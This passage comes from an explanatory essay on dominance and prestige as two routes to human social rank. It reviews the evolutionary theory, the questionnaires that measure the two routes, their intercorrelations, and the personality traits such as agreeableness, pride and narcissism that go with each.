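# Dominance and Prestige: Why People Differ in How They Seek Status

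## What are dominance and prestige?

Dominance and prestige are two ways of gaining rank in a group. For example, two workers on a building crew might usually get their way. One relies on dominance: he has a temper, and the rest of the crew do what he wants because anyone who crosses him can expect a shouting match, missing tools and a bad word to the site manager. The other is a carpenter who has prestige. Nobody is afraid of her, but she has seen many kinds of roof fail, so people bring her their problems and usually move a beam when she thinks it should go somewhere else.

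The man with the temper has dominance, which means he gains rank through force, threat or intimidation, and others defer to him out of fear. The carpenter has prestige, because she gains rank through valued skill, knowledge or generosity, and others defer to her freely. To defer is to give way to another person's wishes, judgement or claim to a resource. Both people have social rank, which is standing in the group, however it was gained. Rank shows in how much someone influences what the group decides or does, how much attention others give them, and how much access they have to things that several people want. Status is a narrower term that means respect and esteem from others, and the man with the temper may have very little of it.

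*Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) uses Henry Ford II as an example of dominance and Warren Buffett as an example of prestige. Ford, who headed the Ford Motor Company for decades after the Second World War, humiliated and punished employees at will and reminded those who contradicted him that his name was on the building. He is also credited with reviving the firm. Buffett has a reputation for steering decisions at his company without controlling each one, and business leaders travel to Nebraska to ask his opinion. The psychologists chose the two men to illustrate the idea, so the examples are not evidence for it. Neither man is a pure case, since both had a chief executive's control over other people's jobs.

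### The argument of 2001

The distinction goes back to *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001). Earlier researchers tended to hold one of two views. Some thought that groups give influence to their most able and committed members and that bullying doesn't win it. Others thought that human rank, like rank among apes, rests on threat and aggression. Henrich and Gil-White accepted both processes and traced them to different points in human evolution.

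Dominance is the older of the two. Animals that live in groups repeatedly compete for the same food and mates, and they risk injury if they fight every time. Chen Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in humans*, use the hawk–dove game, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, to explain why yielding can be better than fighting. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. Two doves split it, while a hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, and if each is equally likely to win and the loser suffers an injury whose harm is C, measured on the same scale as V, each gets (V − C)/2 on average. Suppose that every animal is a hawk or a dove for life and that C is greater than V. The population then settles where hawks and doves do equally well, which happens when the share of hawks is V/C. For a meal worth 2 and an injury whose harm is 8, a quarter of the animals are hawks, and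 some meetings still end in injury. Animals that can switch between the two roles can avoid this by using a visible difference, such as size, the result of the last fight or who arrived first, to determine which one takes the food and which one backs off. When many pairs do this, they often form a rank order from top to bottom.

Chimpanzees and bonobos, the closest living relatives of humans, have dominance hierarchies in which high rank brings food and matings. *By Reverence, Not Fear*, a paper on religion and cooperation, cites observations of baboons in which higher-ranking females ate 30 per cent more food than lower-ranking ones. Human infants seem to understand dominance early. At six to ten months, they use size and strength to predict who will yield and who will get a contested object. Chen Zeng and her colleagues suggest that humans and other primates probably share a genetic basis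 for this, which is plausible, though early appearance alone would not prove it.

Prestige depends on learning from others, which other animals do much less than humans. Humans rely on techniques, norms and know-how that they learn from one another, and Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, describe how a second kind of rank could grow from that reliance. Someone who copies a poor hunter learns to hunt poorly, so natural selection favoured people who could rank possible models (people to learn from) by signs of skill and success.

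Once learners rank the people they could learn from, they all want the same few. Much of what a good hunter knows is hard to pick up from across the camp, so a learner has to get close to him, stay close for a long time and preferably have his good will. In exchange for access, learners defer to him. They help with his projects, give way to him in conversation, praise him in public and bring him gifts. He gains status without threatening anyone. Unlike an ape that gives up a fig in a contest over food, a hunter who shows someone how to fletch an arrow keeps what he shares. But his time and company are limited, so learners compete for them.

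Their deference is also visible to everyone else. A newcomer who cannot yet tell a skilled hunter from a lucky one can see whom others watch, listen to and imitate, and start by learning from those people. Henrich and his co-authors call these signs of deference prestige cues. They save the newcomer a lot of trial and error, but they also allow prestige to diverge from skill, since some people defer mainly because others do.

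The theory also explains why prestigious people have influence even on subjects where they have no special knowledge. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl watching the best hunter in her community. He leaves early, eats a lot of carrots, says a short prayer before he shoots, rubs charcoal on his face and puts a third feather on his arrows. She can't tell which of these habits help him hunt, so she copies most of them. If people copy this broadly, they will pick up a successful person's opinions along with the technique.

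People can attract willing deference by being generous or having many friends and allies, as well as by having knowledge to share. Henrich and colleagues accept this but still treat information as central, because they think other benefits leave too much unexplained. They point out that even young children use prestige cues to choose whom to imitate, and that people ask skilled athletes for advice on all sorts of subjects.

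Many ethnographic reports fit the theory. Among the Andaman Islanders, the anthropologist Radcliffe-Brown found that influence went to men who were skilled in hunting and warfare and were also generous, kind and free from bad temper. Younger men attached themselves to such a man, gave him presents and helped him cut his canoe. In the Kalahari Desert, where people actively discourage anyone from standing out, skilled hunters and speakers still had slightly more influence in discussions. These reports make the theory credible, but they are a fairly weak test of it, because Henrich and his colleagues developed it partly to explain such patterns and nobody can directly observe how prestige evolved.

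### What followers do

Dominance and prestige both lead people to go along with what someone wants, but followers otherwise behave differently. According to Chen Zeng and her co-authors, people fear and avoid a dominant person, while respect and admiration draw them towards a prestigious one. On the building crew, the others would eat lunch far from the man with the temper, and the apprentices would try to sit next to the carpenter. *Rebels with a cause*, a study of how people respond to rule-breakers, describes the typical response to dominance as passive submission. Followers of a prestigious person imitate them, praise them and volunteer to help, without anyone demanding it.

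Cheng and colleagues note that people shift their own views towards those of someone they admire, whereas a threat has no obvious way of changing what people think. But they add that people sometimes follow a prestigious person's wishes while privately disagreeing, to stay in favour. Public agreement is therefore poor evidence of whether someone's influence comes from dominance or prestige.

Dominance and prestige also seem to be expressed through different postures and facial expressions. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* (Tracy and Witkower, 2026) reviews studies in which people appeared prestigious when they expanded their posture, tilted their head slightly up and smiled a little. They appeared dominant when they held an open posture with their head tilted down and a neutral face. The Mayangna, who live in a remote reserve in Nicaragua and see little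 Western media, interpreted the displays the same way. The researchers described dominance to them in everyday words, as being "willing to use aggression and intimidation" to get one's way, and described the prestigious leader as accomplished, admired and ready to share useful knowledge. The distinction therefore seems to be more than academic jargon, since people with so little outside contact could match the postures to these descriptions.

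### Assertiveness, power and leadership

Much confusion comes from the vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues compared how different fields use four common words and found three meanings for "dominance" alone.

| Word | Social psychology and sociology | Personality psychology | Biology | Evolutionary psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Not a core concept | A tendency to be assertive, forceful and self-assured; a desire for control | A fairly stable position won in earlier contests | Deference and attention that come from a perceived ability to coerce |
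| Prestige | Rarely used; roughly the same as status | Not a core concept | Deference, respect and attention from others | Deference and attention that come from being an attractive model or ally |
| Power | Unequal control over resources, often despite resistance | Used interchangeably with dominance and status | Not a core concept | Not a core concept |
| Status | Respect or admiration from others | Used interchangeably with dominance and power | Usually the same as dominance | Unchallenged deference and influence, with dominance and prestige as its two types |

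The personality psychologist's meaning of "dominance" causes the most confusion. An assertive person speaks early and firmly, and says what she wants. She need not frighten anyone, and the carpenter may well be more assertive than the man with the temper. *Whither dominance*, a paper on the primate roots of the trait, cites work suggesting that many scales labelled "dominance", "leadership" or "assertiveness" all measure the same thing. So when a personality study finds that dominant people tend to become leaders, it may have found only that assertive people tend to become leaders. Even researchers who work with the two routes draw the line between dominance and assertiveness in different places. *Rebels with a cause*, for example, includes assertiveness alongside coercion in its description of a dominance strategy.

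Institutional power is control over rewards and punishments that comes with a position. Maner (2017), in *Dominance and Prestige*, contrasts a chief executive, who controls a company's budget, with a schoolyard bully, who holds no office and gets his way by intimidation. Cheng and colleagues add that power is something a person has or lacks, whereas dominance is a way of gaining status that people can use even among strangers with no appointed leader. Power and dominance do reinforce each other. A manager who can dismiss people can also threaten them with dismissal, and Chen Zeng and colleagues report that powerful people tend to use dominant tactics especially when they have lost prestige. Ford's remark about the building was this kind of threat, backed by his position.

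People can come to lead a group towards a shared goal in several ways. Garfield, Hubbard and Hagen (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Leadership*, tested four models of leadership against the ethnographic record, including one based on dominance and one based on prestige. In another, followers prefer and reward a leader who watches for and punishes free-riders, people who share the benefits of joint work without contributing. Because followers want the leader to punish free-riders, the role is hard to classify as based on either fear or admiration.

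### Strategies that anyone can use

Cheng and colleagues describe dominance and prestige as strategies rather than types of people. Each strategy is a set of feelings, thoughts and behaviours that any member of a group can use with more or less success, and they assume that every relationship contains some of both. In their example, a schoolteacher controls rewards and punishments, so some pupils defer to her out of fear. Others in the same classroom defer because they admire what she knows, so whether she is dominant or prestigious depends on the pupil.

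The Big Man, an informal leader whom anthropologists have described across Melanesia, shows the same thing on a larger scale. According to Henrich and colleagues, his closest followers, apart from kin, come to him for his skill and knowledge. People further out care less about what he knows and more about what his following lets him do for them. Others, more distant again, comply because he could turn his followers on them. His prestige with the first group makes his dominance over the last group possible.

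Most studies nonetheless treat dominance and prestige as dispositions that one person has more of than another, and use "a dominant person" as shorthand for someone who uses the strategy across many relationships. This is convenient and often harmless, but it obscures cases like the teacher, whose two reputations might average out to a middling score on both.

### Motive, strategy and reputation

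"Choosing a route" to status can refer to a person's motive, strategy or reputation, and studies generally measure only one of these. A motive is what the person wants, such as to control others or to be admired. A strategy is what the person does, and a reputation is how others see them. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, a study of people who use moral talk to gain status, treats dominance and prestige as motives. Cheng and colleagues measured reputation by asking group members how much they feared and admired one another. The leadership motive, which is the wish to take responsibility for directing a group to a shared goal, belongs to neither route.

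A person's motives, behavior and resulting status can easily fail to match. A surgeon may want her colleagues' respect above all, but lose her temper in every operation and end up feared. A new manager may make threats that everyone finds slightly funny rather than frightening. A gifted mathematician may attract many admirers without wanting them.

The difference has already shaped one dispute over the evidence. In experiments by the sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway and a colleague, a confederate (someone secretly working with the researchers) spoke to others in a domineering way and gained little influence. Some took this to show that coercion fails. Cheng and colleagues reply that the confederate posed no real threat, so the experiments tested attempted dominance, and they argue that a fair test must look at people whom others actually fear. That is reasonable, but such a test leaves out people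 who try to frighten others and fail. It can therefore show that fear brings influence, but not that trying to frighten others is a good strategy, which is what someone deciding how to behave needs to know.

A "choice" can be made without a plan. In game theory, a strategy is a pattern of choices whose payoff depends on what others do, and an animal can follow one without knowing it. Children as young as two form linear dominance orders in their playgroups, presumably without intending to. At least part of prestige is also unplanned. Tracy and Witkower describe a study of judo competitors at the Paralympic Games in which winners were more likely than losers to display parts of the pride expression, a posture that observers read as a sign of prestige. Some of those athletes had been blind from birth and had never seen anyone do it.

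## How are the two routes measured, and are they separate?

Psychologists measure dominance and prestige mainly with questionnaires. People rate statements about themselves or about someone they know, and researchers add up the answers. The wording strongly affects whether the two routes look separate, because people who want respect don't always have it.

### The main questionnaires

Most researchers use the Dominance and Prestige Scales, which Cheng, Tracy and Henrich published in 2010. People rate how well each of 17 statements describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Eight statements are about dominance, such as "I enjoy having control over others", and nine are about prestige, such as "Members of my group respect and admire me". In the peer version, people rate someone else on reworded statements.

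The dominance statement, about enjoying control, measures something close to a motive, while the prestige statement, about having the group's respect, measures a reputation. Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019) pointed out this mismatch in *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*. An apprentice who longs for admiration but gets none would score low on the prestige statement. If he also loves ordering people about, he could score high on the dominance statement even if everyone ignores him.

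Some researchers studied motives using an older questionnaire, the Achievement Motivation Scale of 1989. Maner and Mead, for example, used some of its items in 2010 to measure the desire for dominance and for prestige. The dominance items include "I would make a good leader" and "People take notice of what I say". Neither mentions threats or force, and a gentle, popular headteacher could agree with both.

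Suessenbach and colleagues wrote their own questionnaire to measure three motives separately. They call it the DoPL, for dominance, prestige and leadership. It has ten items for each motive, and there are shorter versions with six or four. Some items are statements, which people rate on six points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Others are goals, such as "Recognition from others", which people rate from "not important to me" to "extremely important to me". These are typical statements:

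| Motive | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Dominance | "I enjoy bending others to my will." |
| Prestige | "I feel sad if nobody recognises my unique talents and abilities." |
| Leadership | "I relish opportunities in which I can lead others." |

Even this questionnaire measures more than what people want. One leadership item, "I am often the leader", describes a position someone already holds. Suessenbach and colleagues included such items on purpose, because they think a motive also shows in what people feel, do and believe. That view is reasonable, but it means their criticism of the 2010 prestige items also applies to some of their own.

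All these questionnaires are fairly reliable, meaning only that people answer the items on a scale consistently. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, and researchers generally want at least .70. The DoPL scales had alphas between .83 and .96 in their first large test. But a consistent scale can still measure the wrong thing. For example, ten questions about leading a team would produce very consistent answers but reveal little about whether someone bullies people.

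### Round-robin ratings

People may not know how others see them, or may not want to admit that others fear them. Researchers therefore often measure reputation with a round-robin design, in which every group member rates every other member. Cheng and colleagues did this with people who had just met and worked on a task together.

The difficulty is that a rating depends partly on who gives it. A timid person may find everyone a little frightening. Suppose that four people rate how much they fear one another, from 1 to 7:

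| Rater | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5.33 |
| Ben | 3 | – | 3 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Cleo | 3 | 6 | – | 4 | 4.33 |
| Dev | 2 | 5 | 2 | – | 3.00 |
| **Average received** | 2.67 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 4.33 | 4.00 |

Ana gives the highest fear ratings and Dev the lowest. The others clearly fear Ben most. The slight difference between Cleo's average (3.00) and Ana's (2.67) is misleading because Ana could not rate herself, so only Cleo's average includes one of Ana's high ratings.

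The standard correction uses both the ratings a person receives and the ratings that person gives. In a group of four, the part of the ratings that is due to the person rated is:

9/8 × average received + 3/8 × average given − 3/2 × group average

For Ana, this is 3 + 2 − 6 = −1. For Cleo, it is 3.375 + 1.625 − 6, which is also −1. Both are one point less threatening than the group average, while Ben is two points more threatening and Dev is exactly average. Swapping "received" and "given" in the formula gives the part due to the rater, which is +1 for Ana and −1 for Dev. Ana's rating of Ben is the group average of 4, plus 1 because Ana is fearful, plus 2 because Ben is frightening, which makes 7.

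Real ratings never add up this neatly. If Cleo were Ben's sister, she might rate him 2 when everyone else is afraid of him. Any difference left after the correction may reflect a particular relationship like theirs or just a careless answer, and one rating per pair is not enough to tell which. The corrected scores are also relative to the group. They always sum to zero, so even among four bullies, someone would score as less frightening than average.

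Ratings like these are informative only if raters agree to some extent. In *The language of power*, Körner, Overbeck and colleagues (2024) distinguish consensus (agreement among raters) from self-other agreement (agreement between raters and the person they rate). In each of their two studies, strangers read short self-descriptions by 200 people and rated the writers' dominance and prestige. The strangers agreed strongly with one another and also with the writers' self-ratings. However, the researchers cite an earlier study in which raters who did not know the people they rated showed almost no consensus about either quality.

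Self-ratings and readers' ratings can also agree because readers like the writer. Someone who thinks well of herself may write a cheerful self-description and give herself a high prestige score. Readers who like her may also give her a high score, without having noticed anything about her prestige in particular.

### Building the DoPL questionnaire

To build the DoPL, Suessenbach and colleagues began with 57 items, some from older questionnaires on the desire for power and some they wrote themselves. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people tend to answer alike. An item's loading shows how strongly it belongs to a group. They kept items that loaded highly on one motive and no higher than .25 on either of the others, while trying to cover each motive broadly.

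In Study 1, 400 people in Britain and the United States completed the questionnaire online. The researchers tested how well different groupings of the items reproduced the pattern of answers. They looked for a score of at least .90 on a common measure of fit, where 1 is perfect. The fit was .93 when they used six items per motive and kept the three motives separate. It fell to about .79 when they merged any two motives and to .65 when they merged all three. The full 30-item version reached only .88, so the shorter scales separate the motives more cleanly.

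The fit improved slightly, to .945, when Suessenbach and colleagues added a general factor that could affect the answers to every item. This factor accounted for 47 per cent of what the items had in common, and the three specific motives accounted for the rest. They think the general factor is a hope for power of any kind. If so, people differ almost as much in how much they want power overall as in which form of it they want.

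Study 2 compared the three motives with two established scales. One was the power scale from the Unified Motive Scales, a questionnaire that combines the best items from several older ones, and the other was the dominance scale from the Personality Research Form. The researchers had power scores for 650 people and dominance scores for 250 of them. Together, the three motives explained 84 per cent of the differences in people's power scores and 81 per cent of the differences in their dominance scores.

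| What explains the differences in scores | Power scale | "Dominance" scale |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership motive alone | 29% | 54% |
| Dominance motive alone | 6% | 2% |
| Prestige motive alone | 3% | 0% |
| Overlap between the motives | 46% | 25% |
| Total | 84% | 81% |

Part of the 84 per cent may come from people answering the same or very similar questions twice, because the researchers took some of their 57 items from questionnaires that included the same power scale. The breakdown is more useful than the totals because it shows that the older "dominance" scale measures mostly the wish to lead. The wish to coerce people adds almost nothing once leadership is taken into account.

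### Unrelated reputations and related motives

A correlation measures how closely two scores go together. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 one score doesn't help predict the other. Cheng and colleagues report that the average correlation between dominance and prestige was practically zero (−.03) across the self-ratings and peer ratings in their 2010 work. So a person whom others fear is about as likely as anyone else to be admired.

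By contrast, people who wanted dominance also tended to want prestige in every DoPL sample for which Suessenbach and colleagues report how the two motives were related. Cui (2026), in *Social power motives, gendered traits, and aggression in eSports*, found a stronger link among players of *Honor of Kings*, a Chinese mobile game in which two teams of five compete.

| People surveyed | Dominance and prestige | Dominance and leadership | Prestige and leadership |
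|---|---|---|---|
| 400 adults, Britain and US | .39 | .48 | .44 |
| 250 adults, Britain | .37 | .37 | .40 |
| 550 full-time employees, Britain | .38 | .33 | .35 |
| 278 full-time employees, US (rank correlations) | .29 | .09 | .17 |
| 295 *Honor of Kings* players | .54 | .78 | .48 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .39 means that about 63 of every 100 people with an above-average desire for prestige also have an above-average desire for dominance. The figure would be 68 at a correlation of .54 and 49 at −.03. So people who want prestige clearly tend to want dominance too, but many want admiration and have little desire to dominate others.

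The simplest explanation is that some people want rank and do not much mind how they get it. A junior manager might hope that her team will admire her and also like the idea that nobody dares to contradict her. She can easily want both, but to get both she would need to be good at her job and able to hurt people who cross her, and having one ability does not give her the other. Her reputation could therefore end up much more one-sided than her wishes. The general factor in Study 1 fits this explanation because it suggests a broad desire for power beneath the more specific motives.

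Dominance and prestige could affect each other even if the correlation between them is near zero, because opposite effects can cancel out. Ambitious people may try harder at both, which would push the correlation up, while people who threaten others may lose respect, which would push it down. Raters may also give people they like higher scores for prestige and lower scores for dominance. Cheng and colleagues found that group members liked those who used prestige and did not much like those who used dominance, so peer ratings probably have some of this bias.

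Part of the correlation between the motives could also come from how people fill in questionnaires. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. In the six-item DoPL scales, agreeing with any dominance or prestige item raises the score, so these people would score high on both motives. This habit is less likely to explain all of the correlation, because the 2010 scales also include self-ratings and the average correlation there is close to zero.

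I would expect the true link to be nearer to the .3 or .4 in Suessenbach's samples than to Cui's .54.

The players' average dominance score was 5.07 out of 7, so on average they leaned towards agreeing with the items, whereas in Study 1 the average answer to the four-item dominance scale fell between "disagree" and "slightly disagree". Cui had adapted the items, and players of a competitive game may have taken them to be about wanting to win. The players' dominance scores also had almost no direct correlation with how aggressively they said they behaved in the game (.10), which is odd for a measure of coercion.

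The correlation between dominance and leadership varies even more, from .09 among the American employees to .78 among the players. The employees' leadership scores were high and fairly similar, and a narrow range tends to shrink a correlation. Even so, wanting to coerce and wanting to lead are clearly not the same everywhere.

### What the scales leave out or mix together

*Structuring Hierarchy Concepts* (Körner, Overbeck and Schütz, 2025) reviewed the field, narrowing more than 16,000 reports to 67 validated scales for power, status, dominance, prestige and related motives, published between 1951 and 2023. It concluded that researchers often use one name for different things (the jingle fallacy) and different names for the same thing (the jangle fallacy). In the Couple Dominance Questionnaire, for instance, partners report who makes the decisions in their relationship. A wife who handles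 the finances because her husband hates doing it would look "dominant", even if she has never threatened him.

The reviewers consider both the self-rated and peer-rated forms of the Dominance and Prestige Scales well validated, but agree that the dominance items mix motives with behaviour. To avoid this problem, they recommend the newer Dominance Prestige Questionnaire, although Körner also led the team that developed it. They describe the DoPL as extensively validated, but say the evidence for its prestige scale is more mixed. They are more doubtful about the Achievement Motivation Scale, whose dominance items might measure a desire for power instead.

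*Overview and Characteristics of Scales Assessing Power, Status, Dominance, and Prestige*, an online table that accompanies the review, rates each scale's quality out of eight. Only one point depends on whether the items match the reviewers' own definition of the concept, so a carefully developed scale could score seven while measuring something other than what its name suggests to most readers.

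One criticism of the research, which is partly right, is that the routes look separate because researchers threw out the items that connect them. Suessenbach and colleagues found that "I like buying things which impress other people" loaded on both dominance and prestige, and their selection rule excludes items like that. Yet showing off is a common way of seeking rank. A man who parks an expensive car outside his rival's house may want both to be admired and to make the rival feel small. Without such items, the three motives will look more distinct than they are.

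But this criticism makes the correlation between the motives more convincing. The researchers selected items that would keep dominance and prestige apart, and the two still correlated at about .4. The correlation would probably have been higher if they had kept the mixed items. The criticism is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the good fit of the three-motive model as proof that people's motives come in three distinct forms.

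The complaint that "dominance" scales mix assertiveness with coercion is stronger. The older dominance scale in Study 2 correlated at .89 with the leadership motive and only .47 with the dominance motive. Researchers also disagree about where individual items belong. The Achievement Motivation Scale includes "I think I would enjoy having authority over other people" as a dominance item, while the DoPL includes nearly the same item in reverse, "I do not enjoy having authority over other people", as a leadership item. The same desire to run a hospital could therefore raise someone's dominance score on one questionnaire and their leadership score on the other.

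Some researchers use different words to avoid this confusion. *Whither dominance* uses "domineering" for the coercive kind and keeps "dominance" for the broader personality trait. Körner and colleagues call the two kinds coercive and agentic dominance, where "agentic" means confident and assertive. Better labels help, but they don't fix earlier findings from scales that mix the two kinds.

Prestige scales have a similar problem, because people can admire someone for being good at something or for being a good person. "Members of my group respect and admire me" could describe both a brilliant but untrustworthy surgeon and a kind neighbour with no special skills. Suessenbach and colleagues define the prestige motive in the DoPL as a desire for admiration mainly for skills and knowledge, but they accept that it can be a general desire for respect, and several of the scale's items don't specify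 what the respect is for.

This could affect the correlation between dominance and prestige. It is hard to threaten people and keep a reputation for kindness, but a feared surgeon can still be an excellent one. If raters mostly think of kindness when they judge prestige, dominance and prestige will look more opposed than if they think of skill. The psychologist Feng Bai has argued that virtue is a route to status in its own right. Researchers cannot test that idea with the most common scales, which combine both kinds of admiration into one score. But the Multidimensional Reputation Scale, which Körner and colleagues recommend for detailed work, has separate scores for social reputation, job performance and integrity, all as judged by others.

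## Which traits go with coercion and which with earned deference?

People who use dominance tend to be disagreeable, aggressive and narcissistic, while those who have prestige tend to be hard-working, confident and well accepted by others. Wanting prestige goes with different traits than having it. People who want it worry a lot about losing their reputation and are hardly any kinder or calmer than average.

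Three groups of researchers produced most of the evidence. Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2010) report two studies in *Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status*. In the first, 191 students, most of them women, rated their own dominance, prestige and personality online. In the second, 91 men from university baseball, soccer, volleyball and rugby teams described their own personalities, and each rated five randomly chosen teammates for dominance and prestige. The men had all been on their teams for at least four months, long enough to learn which teammates people feared or looked up to.

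Suessenbach and colleagues studied motives using answers from the 400 British and American adults who had tested their questionnaire. In *Dominance and Prestige Motivations to Lead in Adolescence*, Tackett, Brandes and colleagues (2025) also studied motives in 388 teenagers aged 13 to 18 and 563 students aged 18 to 23.

The table shows how each trait correlates with dominance and prestige. Participants always described their own traits, so the "rated by" column shows only who rated their dominance and prestige. Figures in italics are too small to rule out chance.

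| Trait | Motive or reputation | Rated by | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Reputation | Students themselves | −.61 | .27 |
| | Motive | Adults themselves | −.34 | *.12* |
| | Motive | Teenagers themselves | *−.07* | .20 |
| Conscientiousness | Reputation | Students themselves | .15 | .39 |
| | Motive | Adults themselves | *−.02* | .18 |
| | Motive | Teenagers themselves | .23 | .22 |
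| Extraversion | Reputation | Students themselves | .20 | .59 |
| | Motive | Adults themselves | .23 | .29 |
| | Motive | Teenagers themselves | .54 | .31 |
| Neuroticism | Reputation | Students themselves | *.13* | −.39 |
| | Motive | Adults themselves | *−.10* | *−.04* |
| | Motive | Teenagers themselves | −.17 | *−.08* |
| Aggression | Reputation | Students themselves | .55 | −.38 |
| Verbal aggression | Motive | Adults themselves | .54 | *.14* |
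| Self-esteem, apart from narcissism | Reputation | Students themselves | −.16 | .45 |
| | Reputation | Teammates | *−.03* | .24 |
| Narcissism, apart from self-esteem | Reputation | Students themselves | .56 | .15 |
| | Reputation | Teammates | .22 | *.17* |
| Narcissistic admiration | Motive | Adults themselves | .55 | .58 |
| Narcissistic rivalry | Motive | Adults themselves | .64 | .31 |
| Hubristic pride | Reputation | Students themselves | .48 | −.17 |
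| | Reputation | Teammates | .36 | *−.01* |
| Authentic pride | Reputation | Students themselves | .19 | .51 |
| | Reputation | Teammates | *.01* | .33 |
| University grades | Reputation | Students themselves | *.08* | .24 |

The pride figures for the teammates come from a statistical model that accounts for each man rating several others, so they are not strictly correlations. The students' dominance scores also mix motive with reputation.

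Agreeableness, the tendency to be kind and cooperative, has a correlation of −.61 with dominance, the strongest negative correlation in the table. If scores follow a bell curve, about 71 of every 100 students with above-average dominance are less agreeable than average. Among adults, agreeableness has a correlation of .12 with the desire for prestige. About 54 of every 100 adults with an above-average desire for prestige are therefore more agreeable than average, close to the 50 expected if the two were unrelated.

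### Having prestige and wanting it

Students who thought their group respected them said they were less aggressive than others and lower in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety, anger and mood swings. Among the 400 adults, wanting prestige was almost unrelated to verbal aggression, anger (.07) or neuroticism.

One explanation is that hostile people struggle to keep others' respect but can want it as much as anyone. A chef who screams at his staff may badly want the respect of his whole trade. If this explanation is right, calmness helps people gain prestige but doesn't make them want it more.

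Another explanation is that people who like themselves give flattering answers to every question. The team study avoids this problem because teammates rated the athletes' prestige, while the athletes described themselves. Prestige correlated with self-esteem at .24 in that study, compared with .45 among the students, and showed only a weak negative trend with neuroticism. So flattering self-descriptions probably account for part of the students' results, though differences between the samples could also matter.

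Fear of losing their reputation most distinguishes people who want prestige. It correlated at .56 with the prestige motive, .22 with the leadership motive and .19 with the dominance motive. Some of the correlation with prestige comes from overlapping questions, since someone who feels sad when nobody recognises her talents will naturally worry about her reputation. But the result also fits the theory, because a person who relies on willing deference can lose it whenever others change their minds.

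The results for dominance look more similar across the two kinds of measure. Aggression correlated at .55 with the students' dominance scores, and verbal aggression at .54 with the adults' desire for dominance. The questions also overlap here. One item in the adults' dominance scale is "I am willing to use aggressive tactics to get my way", so anyone who agrees with it will probably score high on an aggression questionnaire.

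Extraversion goes with both routes, but one part of it seems to go mainly with prestige. Cheng and colleagues split extraversion into assertiveness and enthusiasm. Assertiveness went with both dominance (.46) and prestige (.56); speaking up is useful whether people fear or admire the speaker. Enthusiasm, which means being warm and excited about things, went with prestige (.45) and, if anything, had a slight negative relationship with dominance (−.11).

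Cheng and colleagues expected conscientiousness to go with prestige because skills take practice, and they found that it did. They expected no such link for dominance, since frightening people takes less training, but the students' dominance scores had a weak positive correlation with conscientiousness. The researchers suspect that dominant people exaggerate how hard-working they are. The link did not reappear when teammates rated dominance.

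### Two kinds of pride

Psychologists distinguish authentic pride, a feeling of accomplishment and confidence, from hubristic pride, which is arrogant and conceited. A student who is pleased that months of revision paid off feels authentic pride. If she concludes that she is simply better than her classmates, her pride is hubristic.

Cheng and colleagues proposed that each kind of pride evolved to support one route to rank. Hubristic pride includes a feeling of superiority, which makes it easier to push people around, and it goes with hostility and manipulation, which help to build a fearsome reputation. Authentic pride typically follows success that people credit to their own effort, so it rewards practice and encourages more of it. In this account, pride leads people towards one route, so they don't need to work out which would suit them.

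The results match this fairly well. Hubristic pride went with dominance and authentic pride with prestige, whether students rated themselves or athletes rated their teammates. Authentic pride also correlated weakly with dominance among the students (.19), but not in the teammates' ratings.

However, both studies measured how prone people generally are to each kind of pride, and neither followed anyone over time. The athletes' pride may have shaped their reputations, or years of successfully intimidating people may have made some of them arrogant. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a feedback loop in which pride helps people gain status and status then makes them prouder. That seems likely, but correlations measured at a single point in time can't show it.

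Observers cannot tell from posture or facial expression alone which of the two kinds of pride a person is showing, so they have to rely on context. Tracy and Witkower describe research in which people judged a display of pride as hubristic when the person had no clear reason to be proud. A goalkeeper who raises both fists after a brilliant save will look proud of what he did, but he will look conceited if he does the same after the striker misses an open goal.

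### Narcissism and other dark traits

Narcissism and self-esteem both involve thinking well of oneself, so Cheng and colleagues statistically removed the overlap between them. Self-esteem then correlated with prestige. Narcissism correlated strongly with dominance among the students (.56) and weakly with prestige (.15).

In the team study, narcissism correlated at .22 with dominance and .17 with prestige. Cheng and colleagues treat the correlation with prestige as no relationship, and conclude that narcissists may think they have prestige but that their teammates disagree. That conclusion is too strong. The correlation is slightly higher than it was among the students, and it fails to reach statistical significance mainly because the sample had only 91 athletes, which means the true value could plausibly lie between about −.04 and .36. The data don't show that teammates disagree with narcissists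 about their prestige, or even that narcissism is more closely tied to dominance than to prestige when others do the rating.

Suessenbach and colleagues used a questionnaire that divides narcissism into admiration and rivalry. Admiration means seeing oneself as special and trying to charm others into agreeing. Rivalry means putting other people down to stay above them. Admiration correlated about equally with the motives for dominance (.55), prestige (.58) and leadership (.56). Rivalry correlated much more strongly with dominance (.64) than with prestige (.31) or leadership (.16).

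Narcissism goes with both routes partly because the word covers two habits, boasting and belittling others. A surgeon who steers every conversation towards her own operations may want admiration, dominance or the top job, and we can't tell which from her boasting alone. If she also belittles her colleagues' operations, she is more likely to want dominance. The desire for prestige still correlates with this kind of rivalry at .31, though Suessenbach and colleagues had predicted no link.

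Narcissism is one of the dark traits, along with Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation), psychopathy (callous and impulsive behaviour) and sadism (enjoying other people's suffering). In 2021, Blötner and colleagues examined a questionnaire that measures all four. According to Tackett and colleagues, psychopathy and sadism went more with dominance than with prestige, while narcissism and Machiavellianism went with both.

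The result for Machiavellianism makes sense, because a manipulative person can cultivate admiration as easily as fear. He might praise the right people, share credit when the boss is watching and volunteer only for visible jobs. A sadistic person would find it harder to win admiration. But all the measures were self-reports, and people who enjoy cruelty may not admit it.

### Why the results for agreeableness conflict

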